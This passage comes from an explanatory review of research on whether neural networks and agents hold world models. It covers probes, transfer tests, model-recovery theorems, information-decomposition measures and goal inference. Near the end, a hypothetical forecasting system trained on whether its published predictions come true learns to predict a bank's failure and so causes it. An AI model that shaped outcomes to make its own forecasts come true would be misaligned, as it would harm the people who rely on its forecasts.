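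The network still gave bad directions because it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. Its patterns for 4,516 intersections occupy a small part of its activation space, so they overlap. The signal for the taxi's position becomes weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination, which almost never happens in the training data. Another intersection's pattern can then interfere, and the network may choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's. In Vafa and colleagues' map test, the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training.

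The compression test had detected the same problem. Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct shared intersection from the network's activations after both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, even though 94 pairs failed the test. When they strengthened the correct position after each move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success in a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%. Some failures remained, but the improvement is hard to explain if the network had no usable map.

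Their results for the networks trained on shortest routes support the original conclusion. They could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of the intersections, and a probe found the correct next intersection for only 24% and 12% of the moves tested. The earlier probe's scores of 91% and 92% were averages over examples, so busy intersections counted for more.

All three networks also had a representation of the direction to the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. With it removed, the random-walk network still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations. The network therefore stores the layout of the streets separately from the direction to the destination.

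A behavioural failure shows that some part of the system is unreliable, but not which part. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an even harsher test, in which an adversary builds legal chess games designed to make a network break the rules. The adversary succeeded against every network tested. None of them therefore has a flawless model of chess, but a network could fail in the same way if its model had small errors or if it occasionally misapplied the model.

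### Transfer to new tasks

People who understand how something works can usually apply that knowledge to a new problem after seeing a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They give a trained network many small, artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world. If the network has learned that state, it should give the same answer to two inputs that lead to the same state, and should often give different answers when the states differ. The second check is needed because a network that always gave the same answer would pass the first.

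Their main example is a transformer trained on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of gravitational forces. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them was not Newton's law. The formula also changed when they used a different set of solar systems.

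This is good evidence that the network had not learned Newtonian mechanics in a form it could reuse. But astronomers could predict orbits from Kepler's geometric rules before anyone had a theory of gravitational force, so the network may have accurately modeled how positions change without representing force. A failed transfer test is evidence that the network lacks the particular model the researchers tested for, or that it cannot use that model during further training.

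In Othello, the networks tended to treat two boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the discs were in different places. The taxi network does something similar: for 91% of intersections, its pattern is closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns. That network also has a detailed map, so grouping by legal moves does not show that a network lacks one. The grouping even helps, because when the network mistakes one intersection for another, the turn it chooses is often still legal.

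Successful transfer to a new task is of more practical value than a probe result, because it shows that the system can use what it has learned. Networks that did better on Vafa and colleagues' test also learned new tasks better, and some of the intrinsically motivated agents described earlier reused one model for several tasks. Success on one new task may still depend on a shortcut that also works on the original task, so the evidence is stronger when the new tasks are varied.

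### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Probes and interventions need access to a network's activations, and transfer tests need further training. Richens and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an agent's choices alone are enough to recover a model of its environment, with a known limit on the error. Their theorem applies to agents that accept goals as instructions.

A goal in the theorem is an ordered list of sub-goals, each of which the agent must achieve now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer alternative lists. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest list. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80%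 of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The limit must hold for every goal up to depth n.

The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. The environment must have a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, and the agent must be able to reach any state from any other.

Suppose we want to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. The procedure is as follows:

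1. Choose a number of pulls, such as ten, and a threshold k.
2. Give the agent an either-or goal. It can first press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pulls, or first press a blue button and have it open more than k times. After each pull it must return to the lever.
3. Record only which button the agent presses first.
4. Repeat for every k from 0 to 10, and find the point at which the agent switches from blue to red.
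5. Divide that k by ten to estimate the probability.

If the door opens with probability 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. The best possible agent therefore switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 0.7. An agent with a δ of 0.5 may choose the worse option if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

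In general, if P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each pull uses two sub-goals and the first button uses one, so 25 pulls give a depth of 51. For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the error bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1 when δ is 0, and √(0.5/25), or about 0.14, when δ is 0.5. An agent that fails quite often can still reveal a fairly accurate model if it can handle deep goals. For a perfect agent the bound is loose, because the switch comes within one opening of the expected 12.5, so the error is at most 0.04.

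If the agent is imperfect, high accuracy requires very deep goals. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the error bound falls to 0.01 only at a depth of 10,001. The probabilities of rare events are also hard to recover. If P is 0.01, the bound at a depth of 51 is about 0.02 even when δ is 0. This is larger than P itself, so the agent need not distinguish a rare event from an impossible one.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from records of random moves and became more capable with longer records. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the depth the agents could handle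 with an average failure rate of 4%.

The decrease in error is better evidence than the low average error. With 20 possible next states, the average transition probability is 0.05, so a useless model that set every probability to zero would have an average error of only 0.05.

The theorem gives no useful bound when n = 1, and Richens and colleagues proved separately that agents with one-step goals need no world model. Such an agent only has to choose the action most likely to achieve the goal immediately. Suppose it prefers the lever to a switch. The lever might open the door 90% of the time and the switch 60%, or the lever 2% and the switch 1%. The agent would make the same choice in both cases, so an observer can't use its choices to bound either probability.

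If the procedure succeeds, the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition function, but this does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. If the procedure fails, the agent may still have an accurate model and plan badly with it. A probe might then find the model.

### Random choices and hidden states

Most real agents could not meet a guarantee that covers every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low average regret over a set of test goals, and allows the agent to choose at random. It treats each either-or goal as a bet between two options. If the options succeed 80% and 20% of the time, and the agent picks the worse one in a tenth of cases, its success rate is 74%. Its regret is 7.5%, because 74% is 7.5% below the best possible rate of 80%. If the options succeed 51% and 49% of the time, even an agent that always picks the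 worse one has a regret of only 3.9%. Low regret therefore shows that the agent usually chooses correctly when one option is clearly better, but it is weak evidence about the agent's choices when the odds are nearly even. Nayebi proves that low average regret is still enough to recover the transition probabilities with a small average error, which falls as the goals get deeper.

He also considers agents that can't see the full state. The bets are then about future observations, such as whether food will appear if the agent enters the left arm of a maze. An even bet reveals only which side of 50% the agent favours, so chances of 60% and 90% lead to the same choice. To recover the chance itself, the experimenter has to let the agent choose between betting on the event and taking lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 if the agent has no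 regret, but it can be as high as 0.15 if the average regret is 1%.

A related result shows that low regret can also require memory. Suppose the T-maze agent from earlier sees the cue, goes back to the junction and bets on whether the left arm will give it food. If it remembers the cue, it can win 90% of the time. An agent whose memory is the same after both signals wins only half the time on average, for a regret of 44%. An agent with low regret on such bets must therefore store the difference between the two signals. But Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent keeps a distinction that none of its goals depend on.

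*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the original limit on every goal but also allows agents to choose randomly, as long as δ is below 0.5. The method needs this restriction because an agent that tosses a coin between two opposite options succeeds half the time. That is at least half of the best possible success rate, so the agent meets a δ of 0.5 with no knowledge of the world.

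Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. With 25 pulls, the original either-or goal covers more than 33 million possible sequences of openings and failures. His version compares only two sequences, such as the door opening once or staying shut several times in a row. Suppose an optimal agent would rather bet on three failures in a row than on one opening, but would rather bet on one opening than on four failures in a row. The chance of opening must then be between 0.276 and 0.318. For an agent that never chooses at random, his method's error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the original bound.

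His extension of the theorem to hidden states applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so the agent can achieve them by wandering at random, without knowing it has succeeded. It still has to know the relevant probability to make the right first choice. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it would not need to know the hidden probabilities. The result is therefore less relevant to practical agents than its title suggests.

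### Why a good regulator need not have a model

Richens and colleagues point out that an older and better-known theorem, whose conclusion seems similar, proves less than its wording suggests. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their proof shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must follow a deterministic policy, meaning it always does the same thing in the same state. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model.

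Conant and Ashby's definition of a model allows the mapping from states to actions to be constant. Suppose a room stays dark and quiet as long as nobody touches anything. An agent that does nothing in every state keeps the entropy as low as possible, so it is a perfect regulator. Its policy therefore counts as a model, although it contains no information about what would happen if the agent opened the door. Nayebi excludes such cases by requiring a mix of bets that the agent should clearly accept and bets it should clearly refuse, so that an agent that always gives the same answer has high regret.

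Agents that do one task well fall between a constant policy and a fully general agent. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much the best policy for a single reward function reveals about the environment. If every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the policy reveals exactly n log₂ m bits, where n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions. This holds for any reward function that depends only on the state and is not constant.

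With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy contains very little information about most of them. An agent could store all 46 bits as a table with one action for each state and still be unable to predict the result of any action. This agrees with the earlier finding that preparing for every possible reward takes much more exploration than preparing for one.

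Richens and colleagues, Nayebi, and Cifuentes do not refer to a reward function, unlike Harwood and colleagues. They assume that the agent is already competent at a range of goals, and their proofs are the same whether it became competent through reward, imitation, curiosity or evolution. The theorems therefore provide no evidence about whether an agent needs reward to learn a world model. Recovering a model in this way also cannot show which goals, if any, the agent would pursue on its own, because the experimenter supplies the goals and must know them to interpret the agent's choices.

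## Do measures of internal predictive structure track what an agent has learned?

The tests in the previous section all compare a system with something the experimenter already knows. A probe requires the true board or street map, and recovering a model from choices requires goals that the experimenter understands. Another approach measures how well a network's present activity predicts its future activity, which requires only a recording of that activity. If this measure rose reliably as agents learned, researchers could apply it to any system, even one whose environment nobody can describe exactly.

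### Predictive information

Predictive information is the mutual information between a system's present state and its future state, usually one step later. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) calls it time-delayed mutual information and uses it as a measure of predictability. If a lamp is on half the time and has a 10% chance of switching at each step, its present state carries 0.368 nats of information about its next state. A lamp whose state is set at random at each step has no predictive information. A lamp that is always on also has none, because its next state is never uncertain.

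The measure concerns the system's own future, which may be unrelated to its environment. The position of a clock's hands almost completely determines their next position, but it contains no information about the weather. The predictability may also come from outside the system. A network that only copies its input has high predictive information when the input changes slowly and low when it changes fast. An agent could therefore change its score by moving somewhere else, without learning anything.

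### A pair of units that predicts what neither can predict alone

Mutual information treats the whole system as one block. In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition, which divides this information into parts. With two units, some information about a target may be available only from the first, some only from the second, some from either (redundant information), and some only from the two together (synergistic information).

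In 2019, Pedro Mediano, Fernando Rosas and colleagues extended the method to systems that change over time. Their integrated information decomposition applies the same four categories to both the present and the future, which gives 16 terms. One term is the information that only the pair together carries now about what only the pair together will show next.

Suppose units A and B can each be on or off, and the only regularity is in whether they match. If they match now, they have a 90% chance of matching at the next step, and if they differ, they have a 90% chance of differing. Everything else is random. Someone who sees only A learns nothing about the next state of A, of B or of the pair. Someone who sees both can predict whether they will match, which gives 0.368 nats of information about the pair's next state. The current state of the whole predicts the next state of the whole, but not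 the next state of either unit alone, which researchers call causal decoupling. If A instead switched on when the two units had just differed, and B stayed random, the whole would predict the next state of one part, which they call downward causation.

The measure Φ_r combines nine of the 16 terms. Their sum is

Φ_r = I(pair now; pair next) − I(A now; A next) − I(B now; B next) + R,

where I is mutual information and R is the redundant information that each unit carries about the future of both. The two subtractions remove R twice, so the formula adds it back once. Φ_r is therefore roughly the amount by which the pair predicts its future better than two units that each predict only themselves.

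*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) defines the measure as downward causation plus whole-to-whole information, which leaves out the five of the nine terms that start from the parts. The table compares this definition with the nine-term one, in nats.

| How the units behave | Total predictive information | Φ_r, nine terms | Terms from the whole only |
|---|---|---|---|
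| Only matching or differing persists | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Each unit keeps its own value 90% of the time, independently | 0.736 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Both units always have the same value, which persists 90% of the time | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |

The definitions give different results for the second row, where the units never interact, and the difference comes from the rule for calculating redundancy. Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that two sources and one target give three equations for four unknown quantities, so researchers have to add a rule. A common one, used in the table, sets redundancy to the smaller of the amounts of information that the two units carry separately. In the second row, A carries 0.368 nats about its own future and B carries 0.368 nats about a different future. Under this rule, these equal amounts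 count as shared information, and the decomposition then has to include 0.368 nats of synergy to reach the correct total. Riedl and Rosas describe the rule as standard for Gaussian variables but say it may be unsuitable elsewhere. Several alternatives exist, and some of the principles behind them are incompatible.

### Reducing a network to two numbers

A network has far more than two units, and the number of terms grows so fast that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources. Pigozzi and Levin record 64 numbers from each agent at every step and use a shortcut:

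1. They transform each unit's activity so that its values roughly follow a bell curve, and standardise it.
2. For every pair of units, they calculate the correlation r between one unit now and the other a step later, and convert it into mutual information with the Gaussian formula −½ ln(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.14 nats and one of 0.9 gives 0.83.
3. They treat these values as the strengths of links between units and split the network into two groups with weak links between them.
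4. They average the activity within each group, which leaves two numbers per step.
5. They decompose the predictive information of these two numbers and take the median over the episode.

The Gaussian formula detects only linear relationships. In the first row of the table, the correlation between any unit now and any unit a step later is zero, so this procedure would give the pair a score of zero, even though the pair is the clearest example of what it is meant to measure. It can detect other kinds of synergy. For example, if one unit carries a signal plus noise and another carries only the same noise, a linear method can recover the signal by subtracting the second from the first.

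Averaging also discards much of the structure within each group. The strength of a link depends on r², so two units that always move in opposite directions are strongly linked and tend to end up in the same group. Their average is then constant, however much information they carry. A network with a low Φ_r may therefore still have integrated structure. A high value describes only the two group averages, and dividing the network differently might give a different result.

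### Does Φ_r follow reward?

Pigozzi and Levin applied the procedure to ordinary reinforcement learning agents, which do receive a reward. They used six environments, ranging from balancing a pendulum to Crafter, a survival game. In each environment, they trained ten agents for every combination of two learning algorithms and two types of network, one with memory and one without. They tested each agent for ten episodes at each of 21 points during training, for a total of 50,400 episodes.

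They described how Φ_r changed using features such as its trend, spread and number of peaks, and compressed these features into two dimensions. They then found the direction in this plane that was associated with higher reward. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the direction in which Φ_r's features moved. It is 1 if the directions are the same and −1 if they are opposite.

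| Environment | Long-run alignment | Average step-by-step alignment |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pendulum | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Ant | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Walker2D | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Crafter | −0.95 | 0.00 |

The long-run scores compare the start of training with the end. Pigozzi and Levin conclude that Φ_r reflects a slow reorganisation of the network that accompanies better performance, while its short-term changes are mostly noise. They suggest that the reversal in Crafter may come from the longer early exploration the game requires.

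High scores can easily occur by chance. Two random directions in a plane have a cosine above 0.71 or below −0.71 half the time, and four of the six results lie in that range. Pigozzi and Levin did find that the scores were significantly higher than those from random projections, and that using up to eight dimensions gave similar results. But the scores did not differ significantly from those of standard measures such as entropy and autocorrelation, so the alignment isn't specific to Φ_r. If an alignment of −0.95 also counts as support, it is hard to see what strong result would count against the hypothesis. Even a score of 1.00 doesn't mean that Φ_r rose during training, because the direction also depends on features such as the number of peaks.

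The researchers also tested whether a statistical model could predict an agent's final reward from Φ_r in the first fifth of training. Φ_r gave better predictions than the best single standard measure in all six environments. But all the standard measures together gave better predictions than Φ_r alone in four environments, equally good ones in one and worse ones in one. Adding Φ_r to the combined measures improved the predictions in three environments and did not worsen them in the other three.

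Φ_r therefore seems to summarise several properties of a network in one measure, and sometimes adds information beyond them. That could be useful for spotting unpromising training runs. The results are weaker evidence about learning, because the standard measures did not include the most obvious predictor, the reward the agent was already earning. The 40 runs in each environment also came from four combinations of algorithm and network. If some combinations usually end with higher reward, a measure could predict an agent's final reward just by reflecting which combination it used, without tracking anything it had learned. Pigozzi and Levin accept that their results don't show whether Φ_r contributes to learning. To find out, researchers would have to change Φ_r and see whether learning changes too.

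### An agent that drifts to the quietest zone

These agents all learned from reward, so they can't show whether Φ_r would behave the same way without it. Pae (2026), in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents*, built an agent that makes such a test possible. On a grid of 15 × 9 cells, the agent senses the eight cells around it and can move in four directions or stay where it is. The grid has three zones with the same layout but different sensory noise, with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the left, 0.3 in the middle and 0.05 on the right.

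The agent has two internal states. The fast state, z, encodes what the agent senses now. The slow state, g, blends its previous value with new input, and a training penalty discourages it from changing quickly. The agent predicts its next observation from g and its chosen action. Both states influence the policy, but training the policy cannot alter g. Pae intends g as a simple model of a "perspective", a lasting background assumption about what kind of world the agent is in.

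The agents receive no external reward. The policy learns from the prediction error that follows each action, which serves as an intrinsic penalty. During the first 20 of 200 training episodes, the agents moved through all three zones. By the last 20, they spent nearly all their time in the quietest one, as expected from the dark-room argument. Although Pae places the work within active inference, the policy does not minimise expected free energy. It learns only which actions tend to precede low or high error, with no term for information gain and no comparison of plans.

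The printed formula for the policy's loss does not match this behaviour. It is

loss = −(c − b) ln π(a),

where c is the prediction error after action a, b is a running average of past errors, and π(a) is the probability that the policy gives the action. Suppose an action leads to an error 0.2 above the average. The loss is then −0.2 ln π(a), which gets smaller as π(a) rises. Training reduces the loss, so it would make the action more likely and drive the agent towards noise. The version that Pae published in the proceedings of an AAAI symposium has the same formula. The agents went to the quiet zone, and the text calls the error a cost, so the experiments probably used the opposite sign. Pae (2026), in *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents*, reuses the objective and also describes movement towards predictable regions. This evidence is indirect,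 and confirming the sign would require checking it in the code.

There was also little for the agent to model. The noise levels are the same as in the earlier three-room example, so once the agent has learned what the cells look like on average, it can reduce its error much more by moving than by improving its predictions. The rules of movement are simple and the same everywhere, and nothing else in the grid moves. The reported results cover where the agent goes and how g changes, but not how well it predicts the effects of its actions. The drift is good evidence that the policy learned to lower prediction error, but we can learn little from it about the world model.

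### What the lag in the slow state shows

After training, Pae reversed the noise levels of the left and right zones every 40 steps. The slow state adjusted gradually after each reversal and took a different course depending on the direction of the change. Policy entropy, a measure of how undecided the agent is between actions, fluctuated quickly and differed little between directions. Pae interprets the slow state's dependence on its history as a measurable sign of a perspective. *Same World, Differently Given* (Pae, 2026) later describes the lag as lasting tens of episodes, but the reversals in the original experiment came every 40 steps within a single run.

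Much of the lag is built into the agent, because a running blend of old and new values changes slowly whether or not the agent has learned anything, and the training penalty slows it further. Pae's measure of g also favours a contrast with the policy. Pae reduced g to one number by projecting it onto the line between its averages under the two noise patterns. If g differs between the patterns at all, this projection should tend to rise after one kind of reversal and fall after the other. Policy entropy had no such advantage, because Pae did not choose it to separate the patterns. A fairer comparison would apply the same projection to the fast state and to an untrained agent.

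### Higher Φ_r before training than after

*Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (Pae, 2026) reports Φ_r for 30 agents of this type, with somewhat different training weights from those in the first paper. Each trained agent ran for ten episodes of 500 steps, and Pae discarded the first 80 steps of each episode. The average Φ_r was 1.42 in the slow state and 0.011 in the fast one. When Pae shuffled the time steps of the slow state, its Φ_r fell to 0.009.

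Agents with random, untrained weights had a Φ_r of 2.98, about twice that of the trained agents. If Φ_r tracked learning, the untrained agents should have scored lower. Pae concludes that the size of Φ_r depends mainly on the architecture and does not directly measure what an agent has learned. This negative result is particularly useful because Pae had expected Φ_r to grow with training.

Pae then looked for an effect of learning in the terms that make up Φ_r.

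| Contribution to Φ_r in the slow state | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| From whole to whole (decoupling) | −0.51 | 0.12 |
| From whole to part (downward causation) | 3.41 | 1.22 |
| From the parts | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Φ_r | 2.98 | 1.42 |

The rows do not add up exactly because Pae takes the median of the total over time. The estimator calculates each term separately at every time step and allows negative values, so a negative contribution means the term usually offsets the others. Training reduced the whole-to-part information by almost two-thirds and changed the sign of the whole-to-whole information.

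Trained and untrained agents also reacted differently when the noise levels reversed partway through an episode. In trained agents, whole-to-part information fell by 0.23, while whole-to-whole information did not change significantly. In untrained agents, all three contributions changed significantly. Pae interprets this as a sign that learning produces a stable whole-level organisation, with only the whole-to-part term changing in response to a new environment.

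### Slowness, different inputs and repeated episodes

The shuffling test shows that Φ_r depends on the order of events, but not that the order reflects anything the agent has learned. Shuffling makes any slowly changing signal unpredictable. To see how high slowness alone could make Φ_r, suppose the two halves of a network never affect each other but receive the same outside influences. Each half has a correlation of 0.99 with its own value one step later and with the other half's value at the same moment. If we calculate redundancy by the minimum rule described above, Φ_r is −½ ln(1 − 0.99⁴), or 1.62 nats. With correlations of 0.999, it is 2.76 nats. These values are close to those of Pae's trained and untrained agents.

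Slowness might explain Pae's results, so the study needs a comparison with signals that are equally slow but contain no learned structure. Pae acknowledges this gap and lists such a comparison among several continuing projects. The others involve checking whether the division into halves is stable, measuring the agents at intermediate stages of training, and letting policy training alter the slow state. The study can't yet separate the effects of the "perspective" design from those of training any network with a memory.

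The trained and untrained agents also had different experiences because each moved according to its own policy. The trained agents presumably spent most of their time in the quiet zone while the untrained ones wandered. Some of the difference in Φ_r may come from what they sensed, and playing the same recorded observations and actions to both groups would remove this difference in experience. The windows before and after the reversal also differ in length and in how long the agent has been running. Measuring Φ_r in the same two windows of episodes without a reversal would show how much it changes with time alone.

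Pae's statistical tests treat the 300 episodes in each group as independent, but they come from only 30 networks, and the ten episodes from each network are likely to be similar because they share the same weights. In the worst case, all ten are identical and each group has only 30 independent values. The t value for the difference in Φ_r would then fall from 25.1 to about 7.9, which is still very strong evidence. For the change in whole-to-whole information, it would fall from 8.6 to about 2.7. The averages for individual networks also support that second result, since they were positive in 22 of the 30 trained networks but only 9 of the 30 untrained ones.

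The findings about the reversal are less secure. In the worst case, the drop in whole-to-part information in trained agents is barely significant, with a t value of about 2.1. The claim that whole-to-whole information stays constant is based on a nonsignificant change of 0.04. Even if all the episodes were independent, the data would be compatible with an increase of about 0.11, nearly as large as the average value of 0.12.

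### When a measure rises and falls during learning

Learning can also affect such measures differently at different stages. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the next step of signals from systems such as the Lorenz attractor. They used a related measure, Ψ, which is the information that a summary of the network carries about its own future, minus the information that each unit carries about that future. During training, the prediction error fell steadily, but Ψ fell and then rose. The same value of Ψ could therefore come from early or late in learning.

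The final value of Ψ was more informative, since networks with higher Ψ after training tended to generalise better to unfamiliar signals. Rajpal and Goodman also found a similar fall and rise in recordings from two brain areas of rats learning a maze. These results suggest that a measure like Ψ can track something relevant to learning when researchers follow it over time and compare it with performance on new data.

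Ψ subtracts information that several units share once for each unit, so it can be too low, especially in large networks. Suppose a summary carries 0.5 nats about its own future, and each of ten units carries the same 0.3 nats about that future. Subtracting each unit's contribution gives 0.5 − 3.0 = −2.5, although the units together provide only 0.3. Sas and colleagues correct for this double counting by adding the shared information back. Here, adding back nine of the ten copies gives 0.2, so the summary carries information that no single unit carries. The full correction needs many more terms when groups of units share different information, but researchers can stop partway and accept a less accurate answer.

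Training raises synergy in language models but lowers Φ_r in Pae's agents. Riedl and Rosas describe a study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who decomposed the activity of pairs of components in several language models. Synergy was concentrated in the middle layers, and this "synergistic core" was absent from models with random weights. Removing synergistic components also damaged performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones did. These results are compatible with Pae's because the two studies measured different parts of different architectures. Pae measured a state that carries its own past forward, so that state is predictable even before training. A rise or fall in synergy therefore does not have the same meaning in every system.

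### Is mutual information evidence of causation?

Terms such as "causal emergence" and "downward causation" imply that the whole network makes something happen. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) objects that mutual information depends on which states a system visits, whereas a causal relationship should not. His example is a ring of units in which each copies its neighbour. If the units start at random, each unit's present state carries 0.693 nats of information about the next state of the unit that copies it. If they all start switched off, the information is zero, even though the wiring is the same and each unit still determines the next one's state.

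Hoel instead gives every possible state equal weight. He then asks how reliably each state leads to its effect, and whether the same effect could have occurred without it. A higher-level description is causally emergent if these relationships are stronger there than at the level of the individual parts. *Consilience in Causation* (2025) reports finding causal emergence across more than a dozen measures of causation. Critics have objected to the equal weighting because a real system may never enter most of its possible states. Hoel replies that his newer theory can also detect causal emergence when states are weighted by how often they are observed. In practice, searching through every way of grouping the states quickly becomes impossible as systems grow.

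Hoel is right that Φ_r does not measure causation in this sense. Sas and colleagues, who work with information decomposition, also say that information measures capture statistical dependence and not causal mechanisms. In the example with two slow halves, neither half affects the other, but the decomposition assigns information to the whole because the halves share outside influences. That information is not causal, even if it is called "downward causation". Researchers can test whether a network's internal state affects its behaviour by changing the state and seeing what happens, as they did with Othello-GPT.

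The case for decomposition doesn't depend on this causal reading. Riedl and Rosas argue that people who describe AI systems as emergent or synergistic often mean different things, and that decomposition would define these terms so that evidence could refute such claims. In their view, behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. They recommend decomposition as a way of thinking even where the full calculation is impossible, and accept that simpler measures remain useful. They also say that the theory leaves open what counts as a part, which future to predict, how far ahead to look and how to define redundancy. Researchers have to justify these choices and check whether the result holds when they change them.

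Their reference to a task matters because Φ_r, as Pigozzi and Levin and Pae use it, concerns only the network's own future, so activity unrelated to any task could give a network a high Φ_r. More synergy also doesn't always mean better performance. In an experiment that Riedl and Rosas describe, groups of ten language-model agents had to propose numbers that added up to a hidden target. Groups without special instructions showed strong synergy over time but little coordination. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the combination of the two did.

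### The same predictions, different behaviour

Pae's paper on body-grounded agents measures what an agent predicts more directly, and compares it with what the agent does. In a new 15 × 15 grid, sensory noise decreases from left to right, and an internal "viability" signal tends to rise near the top and fall near the bottom. The agents learn to predict how each action would change this signal, using training targets that the simulator calculates. Some agents also have a training term that makes the policy favour actions with better predicted effects on viability, while other agents make the same predictions without this term.

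Pae trained 30 agents of each type. Both types learned to predict the difference between moving up and moving down accurately. In the last 50 episodes, agents with the extra term typically spent 69.0% of their time in the top-right ninth of the grid, where noise was low and viability rose, compared with 38.4% for agents without it. Agents without the term spent 14.6% of their time in the unfavourable bottom part of the grid, compared with 2.2% for agents with it. Measuring only the accuracy of the viability predictions would have revealed little difference between the two types.

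## Does a predictive model show that a system has goals?

Pae's two types of agent made similar predictions but behaved differently, so it is risky to infer an agent's goals from its predictive model. The reverse inference is safer because the recovery theorems imply that an agent competent at many long-horizon goals must have a model of its environment.

### A model without a goal

A weather forecasting program has a predictive model but no goal. It takes in measurements of pressure, temperature and wind and calculates how they will change. It can be very accurate, but it does nothing to bring about the weather it predicts.

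Adding actions to the model would not change this. Suppose the program also predicts a 60% chance of rain if a plane seeds the clouds and a 40% chance if it doesn't. A farmer who needs rain would send the plane, while the organiser of an outdoor concert would keep it on the ground. Both can use the same program because they supply the preference for rain or dry weather themselves.

We also can't always infer from a system's goals that it has a world model. One-step goals don't require one, and a thermostat can keep a room comfortable with a single fixed rule.

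### AI that predicts without acting

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, note that researchers including the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have called for AI systems that are deliberately not agents. One way to build such a system would be to train it only to predict, and leave the decisions to people. This could work only if a model can predict accurately without having goals, as weather models do.

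The main objection is that a predictor may not stay free of goals. A short program can turn it into an agent by using it to predict the outcome of each available action, then carrying out the action with the best predicted outcome. The predictor stays the same, but the combined system pursues whatever goal the programmer used to rank the outcomes. Predicting people can have a similar effect. A network that accurately predicts a chess champion's moves will win games if someone plays the moves it predicts, because the champion was trying to win.

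Training can also introduce a goal if the predictions affect what happens. Suppose a system publishes forecasts about a bank. If it predicts failure, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails 90% of the time. If it predicts survival, the bank survives 70% of the time. Training that rewards published forecasts for coming true will therefore favour predicting failure, even though most of those failures would not have happened if the system had predicted survival. Training on historical records avoids this problem because the system's output can't change the records.

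A pure predictor is therefore possible, but whether it remains one depends on how people train it and what they connect it to, and measuring its accuracy does not show either of these.

### Different beliefs and desires can produce the same choices

An observer who knows only a system's policy, or how it behaves, can't be sure of its goal or its world model. Richens and colleagues describe three methods that each use two of these to find the third. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does, derives a goal from a policy and a model. Their own procedure derives a model from a policy and a goal.

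For example, here are two explanations of why someone carries an umbrella.

| | Chance of rain | Utility of umbrella (rain / dry) | Utility of no umbrella (rain / dry) | Expected utility (umbrella / none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 20% | −1 / −1 | −10 / 0 | −1 / −2 |
| Explanation B | 50% | −0.4 / −1.6 | −4 / 0 | −1 / −2 |

Under explanation A, the person thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet, while under B they think rain is more likely and mind getting wet less. Expected utility depends only on probability multiplied by utility, so we can raise one and lower the other without changing any choice. Watching how the person reacts to a weather forecast wouldn't distinguish the explanations either, because the forecast would change the person's preferences in the same way under both. To choose between them, an observer has to assume something about the person's utilities,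 for example that winning a small bet is worth the same in any weather.

The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, shows that if the losses from each outcome are given and the world has finitely many possible states, every admissible policy is the best choice under some prior beliefs. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

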